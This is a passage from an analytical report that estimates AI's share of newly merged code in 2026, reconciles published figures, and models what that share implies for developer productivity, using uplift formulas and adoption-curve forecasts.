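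The three middle answers must add up to the first, which prevents totals like 112%. Developers can look up the size of the pull request instead of guessing it. One person usually merges each pull request, so an agent's solo work belongs to somebody and nobody counts it twice. (Pull requests that software merges automatically would still need a separate count.)

The last answer makes it possible to average code instead of people:

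AI code share = sum of (n × a) ÷ sum of (n × t)

Here n is the number of pull requests a developer merged last month, a is the number of unedited AI lines in the latest one, and t is the total number of lines in it. Suppose one developer merged 12 pull requests, and the latest had 160 unedited AI lines out of 200. Another merged 3, and the latest had 10 out of 100. The estimate is (12 × 160 + 3 × 10) ÷ (12 × 200 + 3 × 100) = 1,950 ÷ 2,700, or about 72%. Averaging the two developers' percentages, 80% and 10%, would give 45%. Because a few pull requests are very large, the survey would need thousands of answers, and it should include a second estimate that leaves out the largest pull requests.

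Surveys of AI's share of code should ask developers, because managers rarely see which lines AI wrote. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about gains in value, since they may give less biased answers than the workers themselves, but that advice doesn't suit questions about code share. Two thirds of the 200 managers in the New Relic survey that EconoTimes described chose the same range, and some may have been repeating a figure from a dashboard or a headline. Surveys should collect developers' answers anonymously, through someone other than the managers who set their AI targets, and include developers who don't use AI.

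The survey firm should publish its exact wording and keep it the same between rounds. DORA's *Survey Questions*, from a Google research programme on software teams, is a good model. It prints the questions in full and ties them to the main application or service each respondent works on.

Finally, a survey firm should check a sample of answers against logs for the same pull requests and publish the average error. DX could do this soon, because it collects both kinds of data and has said it will compare them. It would have to use the AI percentage originally logged for each commit, since its software lets developers overwrite that figure with their own estimate.

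## Reconciling the estimates

Most of the published figures for 2026 agree more closely when converted to the same measure, the share of new merged lines that AI wrote, excluding generated files. The table's last column shows whether each figure is probably too high or too low as an estimate of that share for its own population.

Three of the figures come from recent counts. Bodkin and colleagues searched 1,152 public repositories of AI developers for traces of AI. Amplifying (2026) looked for signs of AI agents in the 600 newest public pull requests on GitHub. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) draws on Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing.

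| Estimate | Unit | Population | Date | Value | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeMagIT | Code | Claude's own code | October 2026 | 90% | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Merged lines | Anthropic's production code | May 2026 | More than 80% | Too low |
| Google | Code that engineers approved | Google | April 2026 | 75% | Unclear |
| DX | Developers' estimates for merged code | More than 500 firms on DX's platform | April to June 2026 | 52.7% | Probably too low |
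| JetBrains | Developers' estimates for code produced | Professional developers worldwide | May to July 2026 | 47% | Either way |
| Sonar | Developers' estimates, including assisted code | People who use AI at work | 2025 | 42% | Too high for 2025 |
| GitHub | Pull requests an agent drafted | All of GitHub | September 2026 | More than 40% | Too low |
| Amplifying | Pull requests with an agent's mark | Newest public pull requests | August 2026 | 21% | Too low |
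| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged lines in pull requests with AI traces | Public repositories of AI developers | April to June 2026 | 20.6% | Too low |
| AI World | Pull requests an agent co-authored | Critical open-source repositories | May 2026 | 10% | Too low |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Python functions | US open-source contributors | End of 2024 | 29% | Out of date |

### Checking a share against volume

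A company that publishes both its AI code share and its growth in output gives outsiders a way to check one number against the other:

output multiple × (1 − AI share) = hand-written code relative to the old level

Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day before AI tools and now merges 300, of which AI wrote 60%. The engineer still writes 120 lines by hand, 20% more than before.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. At exactly 80%, the formula gives 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, so people at Anthropic would be writing 60% more code by hand than before they had agents. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic attributes the growth to engineers who direct and review Claude instead of typing, and one employee it quotes had written no code for about five months.

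| AI share | Hand-written code relative to 2024 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 |
| 85% | 1.2 |
| 87.5% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 0.4 |

The result is very sensitive to the share, because each percentage point equals 8% of an engineer's old output. A true figure of 88%, which is consistent with "more than 80%", could therefore account for the whole puzzle. Undercounting could also account for it. If Anthropic's attribution system fails to credit Claude for 7.5 of every 100 merged lines, people are writing only as much by hand as in 2024.

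Generated files, which Anthropic leaves in the total, also matter. Suppose they made up 10% of merged lines in both periods. Of every 100 lines merged in 2024, people wrote 90. Of the corresponding 800 lines in the later period, Claude wrote 640 and build tools generated 80, which leaves 80 for people. Hand-written code would then be at 0.89 of its 2024 level, even if the attribution were exactly right.

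Correcting for chatbots raises the 1.6. If engineers in 2024 pasted 10% of their lines from a chatbot, they wrote only 90 of every 100 by hand, and 1.6 becomes 1.8. But the other explanations are large enough to outweigh this. If people at Anthropic now write half as much code by hand as they did in 2024, which seems more likely than 60% more, Claude writes about 94% of the lines written by Claude or by people. So the 90% in the filing is more believable than the 80%.

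The check works only if the multiple and the share are in the same unit, so a commit multiple can't be compared with a share of lines. For developers who adopted completion tools and both types of agent, Demirer and colleagues found 17.3 times as many lines, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. If these developers wrote no more by hand than before, AI must account for at least 94% of the lines (1 − 1 ÷ 17.3), 64% of the commits and 60% of the pull requests.

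The same calculation gives a very different result for 2024. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports that Daniotti and colleagues found a 3.6% rise in code contributions alongside a 29% AI share. Since 1.036 × 0.71 is 0.74, developers were writing about a quarter less code by hand, though this estimate is rough because it mixes functions with contributions. This suggests AI mostly replaced handwritten code in 2024, whereas agents have mostly added code.

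DX's figures can go through the check as well, although AI already wrote part of the code at the starting date. The formula then divides by the share that people wrote at the start. DX reports that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026, while AI's share rose from 22% to 52%:

(72 ÷ 44) × 0.48 ÷ 0.78 = 1.0

So if developers merged as many pull requests as a year earlier, they wrote as much code by hand. If they merged 30% more, they wrote 30% more by hand, which again seems doubtful. If they merged 30% more but wrote a fifth less by hand, AI's share would be 71%. That figure isn't an estimate, because medians are a poor substitute for totals, but DX's 52% is more likely to understate AI's share of lines than to overstate it.

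### Real differences and differences of definition

The gap between the leading AI companies and everyone else is real. Anthropic's figure and DX's cover almost the same months, and no plausible correction to Anthropic's brings it down to 52%. Company size doesn't explain the gap, since DX found a median of about 50% at organisations of every size. Being a technology firm doesn't seem to matter much among DX's customers either. In the second quarter of 2026, the median technology company spent about $45,000 on AI, compared with $43,000 for the median organisation outside technology. Anthropic's staff had early access to its strongest models, which other firms did not have.

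Part of the apparent lead comes from differences in what people count. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code, and 8,500 people there use its AI tools daily. If all of them merged 2.3 pull requests a week, as DX's daily AI users did in late 2025, the agents' work would be under 7% of the total. Many of the 8,500 surely don't write code, so the true share could be several times higher. It would still be far from AI's share of lines at Stripe, which also includes code that engineers and AI wrote together.

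New projects really do use agents more than old ones, as the studies of public repositories found, although the sampling rules exaggerate the difference.

Most comparisons understate how much of the spread comes from when the estimates were made. DX's estimate rose by 18 points in one quarter, and the share of merged lines that Bodkin and colleagues traced to AI rose from 11.1% to 20.6%. Estimates from April and September can differ by 20 points and both be right.

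Most of the gap between public projects and companies, however, comes from undetected agent work in the public projects. The repositories in the Bodkin study belong to AI developers, and the traces cover only a fifth of the lines, while leading AI firms report 75% or more for their own code. A gap of more than 50 points is hard to explain without a lot of unsigned agent work, even though public projects accept work from outsiders and their maintainers may be more cautious.

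The Bodkin data also make it possible to convert a share of pull requests into a share of lines. In the same repositories and the same quarter, AI had a traceable part in 16.8% of the pull requests that people and agents submitted and in 20.6% of the lines that projects merged. The corresponding odds (the share divided by one minus the share) are 0.202 and 0.259, a ratio of 1.28. Applying this ratio to GitHub's 40% gives odds of 0.86, or a share of 46%. The conversion assumes that the ratio also holds for private code, and it counts every line in an agent's pull request as AI's. But GitHub misses some agents, so 46% is a reasonable floor for the platform as a whole.

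### A weighted estimate for late 2026

An estimate for all new merged code needs an AI-written share and a weight for each part of the software world. A useful division is AI labs and large technology firms, other firms, and public projects.

The 80% share for labs and large technology firms accounts for growth at Google since April and for large firms that are further behind. The 60% share for other firms is based on the DX and JetBrains figures, adjusted for half a year of growth and for heavy AI users merging more code. For public projects, Amplifying's 21% of pull requests would be about 25% of lines. If agents leave a mark on slightly under two thirds of their work, the true share is 40%.

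Weights are harder to find. About 82% of the source code on GitHub was in private repositories in 2025, according to heise online's *GitHub: "Generative AI is now the standard"* (2025). That leaves 18% for public projects, though this measures stored code rather than new code. The public share would be lower, near 7%, using GitHub's 2026 figures from Rojas, which are 2.5 billion public contributions and 34.3 billion commits of all sorts in the year to September. The commit total is uncertain, because GitHub counted 12.9 billion commits in the previous year and Anthropic's article puts the total for 2025 at roughly one billion. A weight of 15% for public projects is a compromise.

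The weight for the large technology firms is a guess. If they and the AI labs employ 2% of the world's professional developers, and each of those developers merges five times as many lines as a developer elsewhere, they produce 9% of the lines. Rounding that to 10% leaves 75% for other firms.

| Group | Weight | AI's share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs and large technology firms | 10% | 80% | 8 points |
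| Other firms | 75% | 60% | 45 points |
| Public projects | 15% | 40% | 6 points |
| All new merged code | 100% | | 59% |

The next table changes one assumption at a time. When a weight changes, the other firms' weight makes up the difference.

| Assumption | Central value | Range tried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other firms' share | 60% | 45% to 75% | 48% to 70% |
| Public projects' share | 40% | 25% to 60% | 57% to 62% |
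| Large technology firms' weight | 10% | 5% to 25% | 58% to 62% |
| Public projects' weight | 15% | 7% to 18% | 61% to 58% |
| Large technology firms' share | 80% | 70% to 90% | 58% to 60% |

The estimate is far more sensitive to the share at other firms than to all the other inputs combined. An error of 10 points in the figures for Google and its peers shifts the total by only one point. Surveying banks, retailers and car makers, and weighting their answers by lines merged, would improve the estimate most. If the five errors are independent, the combined range for the total is 47% to 71%.

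The three groups leave out private personal projects, where agents may write nearly everything, and this favours the upper part of that range. If such projects supply a tenth of new lines and AI writes 90% of those lines, the total AI share rises from 59% to 62%.

The other is the volume check, applied to GitHub as a whole, where monthly merged pull requests have grown about 6.6-fold since the year to September 2024. Multiplying 6.6 by 0.41 gives 2.7, so with AI at 59%, people and ordinary bots would be merging 2.7 times as much work of their own as two years earlier. GitHub has gained users, but probably not that many active ones. If the number of people merging code had doubled and each wrote as much by hand as before, AI's share would be 70%. (This treats a share of lines as a share of pull requests, which biases the check by a few points.)

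A defensible estimate of AI's share of new merged lines in late 2026 is therefore 50% to 75%, with a best single figure a little over 60%. The claim that AI writes a quarter of new code is out of date, and 90% is accurate for only a few companies.

### What an official statistic would need

No private survey can narrow this range much, because vendors survey their own customers or whoever answers. A national statistics office has a register of firms from which it can draw a random sample and, in many countries, the legal power to require firms to answer. If AI's share varies between firms with a standard deviation of 25 points, a sample of about 270 equally sized firms would estimate the average to within 3 points, 19 times out of 20. Because firms differ greatly in how much code they write, the office would need perhaps a thousand, and it should include all of the largest. It would also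 have to sample public repositories and individuals separately, and repeat the survey every quarter.

All respondents would have to count the same thing. The share of merged lines, which suits a company's own logs, would work here too, with mixed lines in a separate column. The office should publish lines merged per developer beside the share, so that anyone can repeat the volume check. Even the total needs a written definition, as the disagreement over GitHub's commits shows.

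The logs behind the answers would need an audit, which could be a simple test. The auditor asks a few engineers to write some changes by hand and others with each AI tool the firm uses, including a chatbot in a browser, then merges them all into a test project. The firm's attribution system labels the lines without access to the record of how each was written. The results show how often the system labels AI-written lines as human and human-written lines as AI. The office could use these two error rates to correct the firm's reported share, as researchers do with a style detector's estimate.

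## What a given share says about how much work is automated

If AI writes 90% of a company's new lines, nine AI lines arrive for every line that a person types, and it is tempting to conclude that the staff produce ten times as much as before. The share alone doesn't support that. A company that merges exactly as much code as it used to, and has AI write nine tenths of it, also reports 90%. Rearranging the volume check from the previous section gives the output multiple:

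M = h ÷ (1 − s)

Here M is the ratio of code merged per person now to code merged per person before AI tools, s is the AI share, and h is the amount of hand-written code relative to its old level. At a share of 90%, M is 10 if people write as much code by hand as they did before, 5 if they write half as much, and 1 if they write a tenth as much.

Even M usually exceeds the uplift, which is how many times more useful output a person produces with AI than without it. This is because coding is only part of the job, AI uses more lines to do the same thing, and code that takes little effort to produce is often code nobody would have written before.

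### From more code to more useful work

If a developer spends four hours a day coding and four hours on design, meetings and review, and AI makes coding ten times faster, the same work takes 4.4 hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has encountered this limit, because human code review became a bottleneck once engineers began to merge more code.

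Thomas Kwa of METR reports that in its 2025 trial, the ten developers who did some tasks with AI and some without added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. This wordiness affects AI's share of the code as well as the multiple. If AI takes 1.8 lines where a person takes one, then an AI share of 90% of the lines is about 83% of what the code does.

The ease of producing code with AI is harder to correct for, because it changes which tasks people choose. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people now finish the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their present work would take without AI. Uplift in value lies between the two if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task.

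METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and needs one hour for a document and one for a pull request. AI doubles the speed of pull requests but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day evenly, so they finish four documents and eight pull requests instead of four of each. The old work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by a factor of 1.41.

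The gap widens as AI gets faster. In a second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| | AI makes pull requests 2× faster | AI makes pull requests 5× faster |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

A line count includes code for tasks that people do only because they take little effort with AI. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's examples from METR's own staff include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

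In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of their code, because much of the extra code has very little value. A reader objected that committed code could have so little value only if its quality had collapsed, which good organisations wouldn't allow. But code can be correct, tidy and well tested and still solve a problem that hardly matters.

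### Kwa's estimate for Anthropic

Kwa's July 2026 note tries to estimate Anthropic's productivity uplift from the eightfold rise in lines of code merged per engineer. Anthropic calls that rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa points out that the figure is also a mean per contributor, so a minority running many agents could account for much of it.

The model needs six symbols:

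- C is the amount of code a researcher produces.
- N is the amount of everything else, such as thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues.
- β is the fraction of working time that went to coding before AI.
- Y is the researcher's total useful output.
- M is the output multiple, here 8.
- U is the uplift, meaning Y with AI divided by Y without it.

In the simplest version, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas production function,

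Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Under this function, people who allocate their time well keep spending the same fraction of it on coding, however fast coding becomes. Kwa also assumes that AI doesn't help with anything except code. N therefore stays the same while C becomes M × C, and

U = [(M × C)^β × N^(1−β)] ÷ [C^β × N^(1−β)] = M^β

If researchers spent half their time coding, the uplift would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8. AI would then be as useful to Anthropic as making every researcher work 2.8 times faster at everything without AI.

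The result depends heavily on β. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable, and notes that a thorough analysis would vary it. With an eightfold rise in code, the uplift is 1.5 if β is 0.2, 2 if it is a third, and 4 if it is two thirds. A survey of how Anthropic's researchers spent their time in 2024 would improve the estimate more than any refinement of the formula.

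Combining the two formulas converts an AI share into an uplift. This table uses β = 0.5 and assumes no AI code at the starting date.

| AI share of lines | Uplift if people type as much as before | Uplift if people type half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 3.2 |

So before correcting for wordiness or low-value code, a share of 90% corresponds to an uplift of two or three times, far less than ten.

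### How easily code can stand in for other work

The simple version assumes a fixed degree of substitution between code and everything else. The general version, a CES function, lets it vary through the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. When σ is high, one can easily replace the other. Cobb–Douglas is the case where σ = 1.

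Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

People now move their hours between coding and other work as coding gets faster. Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time as well as possible, then

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Nobody outside Anthropic has measured g, but M is 8, so for each value of σ the second equation determines what g must have been. Kwa's results, with β = 0.5, are these:

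| σ | Coding speedup per hour (g) | Time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with σ because two effects cancel. If σ is 0.5, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. To write eight times the code in a third of the old coding time, they must produce 23 times as much per hour. Each extra line adds little value, but the speedup leaves most of the day for other work. If σ is 2, each extra line is worth more, but part of the eightfold rise comes from longer coding hours rather than from AI.

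The cancellation is almost exact at M = e² (about 7.4), and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. At other multiples, σ matters much more. For a fiftyfold rise in code, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 13.5 if σ is 2. Anyone who reuses the model for a later year will therefore need an estimate of σ.

Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to set a lower bound on σ. If σ were zero, coding and other work would be perfect complements, and faster coding could at most double the amount of code because researchers would have no use for more, so the eightfold rise rules this out. Kwa thinks that the speedup per hour was below 23 and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time coding. Either of these implies that σ is at least 0.5.

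### Correcting for long and low-value code

So far the model treats every line as equally useful. To relax this, Kwa divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes code and assumes that AI's speedup factor for high-stakes code is only the cube root of its factor for low-stakes code.

If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code, AI must make low-stakes code 22.6 times faster and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster for them to produce eight times the lines. For every 100 lines they wrote before AI, 50 of each kind, they now produce about 590 low-stakes lines and 210 high-stakes ones. Because the two kinds complement each other, the code is worth about 6.2 times as much as before, rather than eight times, and the uplift is the square root of 6.2, or about 2.5. If low-stakes code took up between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, the uplift is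 between 2.3 and 2.7.

Adjusting for wordier code lowers the estimated uplift further. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value for wordiness from the 2025 trial, and dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 gives 4.4. Putting 4.4 into the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

Kwa doubts that the wordiness correction should be that large. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code when that climb began, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones, so wordiness can't explain most of the rise since then. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and more if AI also helps with other work. If it made other work 1.3 times faster, the simple formula would give 3.2.

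The note is Kwa's own view, and it opens with a warning that others at METR disagree and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has hardly any value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. The simple formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush also questions which people Anthropic's figure covers. Another weakness is the assumption that researchers divide their time well. Someone who enjoys directing agents may produce more code than the work needs, and the extra code raises the model's estimate of how valuable code is.

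### Eight times the code and a fifth more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* provides a direct check on Kwa's reasoning. Developers who adopted agents that work alongside them had almost the same increase in code, with 8.4 times as many lines. With β = 0.5, Kwa's formula would give them an uplift of 2.9, but their releases rose by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each adopter over 30 weeks with a developer who had been about equally active exactly a year earlier, since many apparent non-adopters in the same year may have been using AI privately. People often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, so the researchers ran the same analysis on tools without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, made more commits at first, but the increase disappeared. Adopters of Docker, which packages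 software so that it runs anywhere, settled at 23% more commits. Adopters of agents settled at 109% more, so a busy period can explain only a small part of the effect.

To explain why the gains shrink, the study models each stage of production as combining the previous stage's output with human effort, again through a CES function. If AI multiplies one stage's output by A and effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by

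[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

where θ is the weight on the previous stage's output and ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ, as before. Demirer and colleagues chose the θ and σ that best reproduce the gains from completion tools, which help only with writing lines. The best fit is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ is −3. Completion tools multiplied lines by 3.28, and the predicted gain in files is

(0.75 × 3.28^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3) = 1.54

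or 54%. The table carries the same calculation through to releases. The last column applies it to agents, as if they too helped only with writing lines.

| Stage | Completion tools, measured | Completion tools, model | Agents, measured | Agents, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | +228% | (input) | +741% | (input) |
| Files | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
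| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

In this model, even an unlimited supply of lines of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Agents raised releases by twice that, which suggests they also help with the later stages. By the same reasoning, Demirer advises companies to find where people spend too much of their time and apply AI there, according to MIT Sloan.

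More software did reach the public. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month until early 2025, and about 100,000 came out in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any store the study examined. On Apple's App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time and attention for apps than before. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

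The number of releases is an imperfect measure of useful output because it doesn't reflect how much each release improves the software. The study also doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use. Its averages give each developer's percentage change equal weight, so people who did little before affect them as much as the most active developers do. Commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of agent adopters and 62% among the most active quarter.

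### Why the two elasticities differ

Kwa's floor of 0.5 doesn't contradict the fitted value of 0.25, because the two describe different things. Kwa's σ relates coding to all the other work a researcher does, and researchers can move hours from one to the other. The σ in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* relates the output of one stage, such as finished files, to the human effort at the next, with that effort held fixed. The fit also covers only completion tools from 2022 and has two free parameters for five measured gains. Demirer and colleagues call it suggestive and don't claim to have identified the real production function.

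Little of the disagreement comes from σ itself. If σ were 0.25 in Kwa's equations, an eightfold rise in code would require coding to be about 270 times faster and would leave researchers coding for 1.5% of their time, which is why Kwa would reject that value. But their output would still be about 2.5 times as high. If they couldn't move any hours from coding to other work, eight times the code would raise their output by only 26%. So the gain depends mostly on whether researchers can use the time that AI frees.

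Researchers at an AI company are probably well placed to do that, because they can run a script once, learn from the result and move on without packaging a release. Developers of public projects often have to wait for reviewers, testers and users, and they can't shorten that wait by reallocating their own hours. The releases in Demirer's data are therefore a better guide for ordinary software products, and Kwa's range is a better guide for research staff.

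Kwa's floor is also weakened by its reliance on the uncorrected eightfold rise. With the multiple corrected to 4.4, an elasticity of 0.25 requires a coding speedup of about 31 and leaves 7% of working time for coding. That share is still low, but no longer absurd for a company where some people have stopped writing code. Someone who believes that σ is 0.25 could also reverse Kwa's argument and conclude that Anthropic's researchers produce more code than they can use.

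### Hours of work in the Codex repository

Another approach is to estimate how long the finished work would have taken without AI, rather than count lines. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this for 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and mid-June 2026. It asked three AI models how many hours an experienced engineer, working alone without AI, would need to produce each change, and used the middle answer. It then spread those hours evenly over the days on which the contributor had made commits, and added up each person's hours for each day. The analysis covers the 41 people with official write access.

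| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The last column is the most striking because it shows days with more than 24 hours of estimated work, which is more than anyone can do in a day. These made up about 9 in 1,000 contributor-days in the second half of 2025 and 69 in 844, or 8%, in the spring of 2026. Epoch compares the 8% with 2% a year earlier, which is a weaker baseline because it rests on two days out of 101. Three quarters of the contributor-days in the latest quarter still held less than 12 hours of estimated work.

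Epoch's time estimates are uncertain. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and if the middle estimate is twice the true time, a day counted as 24 hours of work really contained 12. Epoch also has no independent check on how it assigns hours to days. An engineer who works for three days and commits everything on the third will seem to have done three days' work in one, with or without AI. That habit should have affected 2025 as much as 2026, so the rise between those years is more trustworthy than the level in either.

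Epoch treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently. Uplift on new tasks exceeds uplift in value for the same reason. Epoch's approach comes from a February study by Amy Deng at METR, which estimated time savings from transcripts of agents' sessions. METR (2026) describes the result as a soft upper bound and warns that a tenfold time saving on the tasks people give to AI probably doesn't mean ten times the value. METR found that the models' estimates were within a factor of two to three of human ones, but that check doesn't apply to Epoch's version, because Epoch's models read code changes instead of transcripts.

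### What Anthropic's staff reported

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, as without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they took on only because it had become easy. But Anthropic thinks many respondents may not have considered such details, and it expects the true uplift was somewhat lower.

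Kwa's formula gives a rough test of whether an eightfold rise in code could produce a fourfold uplift. Researchers would need to have spent two thirds of their time coding before AI, and every new line would need to be as valuable as an old one. If they spent half their time coding, AI would also need to have doubled the speed of everything else. Both are possible, but Anthropic's own caveat about the eightfold figure makes them less likely.

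In its survey of technical workers, METR examined the seven people who reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt disputes the fourfold figure. If staff had in effect sped up fourfold at all their activities, Greenblatt would expect AI research to be fully automated much sooner. Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that the speedup is 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. The 1.55 figure is almost the same as the 1.6 that follows from Rush's corrections, and somewhat below Kwa's corrected range. Greenblatt also criticises Anthropic for first publishing the result without the exact question or any indication of how long people spent on it.

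Even an accurate uplift per researcher does not give the speedup of AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. Greenblatt's rough formula raises the speedup of labour to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45, then assumes that research of this kind drives about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the rest. With computing power unchanged, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress about 1.75 times faster. An uplift of 1.55, at a company where AI writes more than 80% of the code, makes it about 1.2 times faster.

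## Fitting a growth curve and reading it forward

AI's share of new code has changed so quickly that a figure from spring is out of date by autumn. Forecasting next year's share means fitting a curve to past shares and extending it. This takes a few minutes, but judging how reliable the forecast is takes much longer.

### The logistic curve

A share can't keep growing by the same percentage every month, because it would soon pass 100%. Forecasters therefore usually choose the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

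share = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

Here t is the date in months, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate, and m is the month in which the share reaches half of K. At any moment the share grows by r × share × (1 − share ÷ K) per month. Growth is almost exponential while the share is small, is fastest at half the ceiling, and then slows down.

*Electricity in international comparison* (2025), which applies the curve to technologies for generating power, explains how to turn it into a straight line. Divide the share by the distance left to the ceiling, and plot the result on a logarithmic axis. With a ceiling of 100%, this is the log-odds:

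ln(share ÷ (1 − share)) = r × (t − m)

A share of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.10, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. Fitting the curve means converting each share to log-odds and drawing the best straight line through the points. The slope of that line is r.

The classic use of this method is Fisher and Pry's 1971 paper *A simple substitution model of technological change*, which studied cases such as synthetic fibres replacing natural ones. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of growth models, still cites it. AI code replacing human code looks like another substitution, although agents have also added a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have written.

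### The Bass model

Frank Bass published a different model in 1969, and *Too Human to Model* (2025) mentions colour television among its first uses. It describes how many people adopt a product, and it separates two reasons for adopting. Some people act on outside influence, such as advertising, and others copy people who already have the product. If F is the fraction who have adopted so far, then

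growth in F per month = p × (1 − F) + q × F × (1 − F)

*Hybrid Galam–Bass Model for Technology Innovation* (2025) associates p with innovators and q with imitators. If nobody has adopted at the start, the solution is

F = (1 − e^(−(p + q) × t)) ÷ (1 + (q ÷ p) × e^(−(p + q) × t))

A higher p makes growth start earlier, and a higher q makes later growth steeper. When p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic equation with growth rate q. To allow for people who will never adopt, forecasters multiply F by a ceiling, which Bass modellers call the market potential.

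The Bass model suits a count of adopters, and the logistic suits a share of code. Adoption and the share of code can be at very different stages. In late 2025, DX found that 91% of developers used AI coding tools while AI wrote 22% of their merged code. A curve fitted to adoption would have shown growth that was almost finished, when most of the growth in the code share was still to come.

Robbes and colleagues have the best public data for a Bass curve, because they count projects that have ever used a coding agent. Their study of established projects has conservative estimates from October, February and April, and a footnote in the accepted version adds a fourth, 31.6% for the end of May 2026. The two fitted columns below use all four estimates and a ceiling of 100%. The Bass curve starts from zero in January 2025, with p = 0.0105 and q = 0.085 per month, and the logistic has r = 0.13.

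| Date | Measured | Bass | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 15% | 14% | 15% |
| February 2026 | 22% | 23% | 23% |
| April 2026 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| End of May 2026 | 32% | 31% | 31% |

Both curves fit to within about a point, but the logistic reaches 90% in April 2028 and the Bass curve in November 2028.

The method changed slightly between the searches. From February to April, the list shrank from 128,018 projects to 127,670, and the number of tools in the charts rose from 54 to 56. The detection rules have probably also grown since October, because Robbes and colleagues expect to revise them often. More rules find more projects, so some of the rise from October to February may come from better detection.

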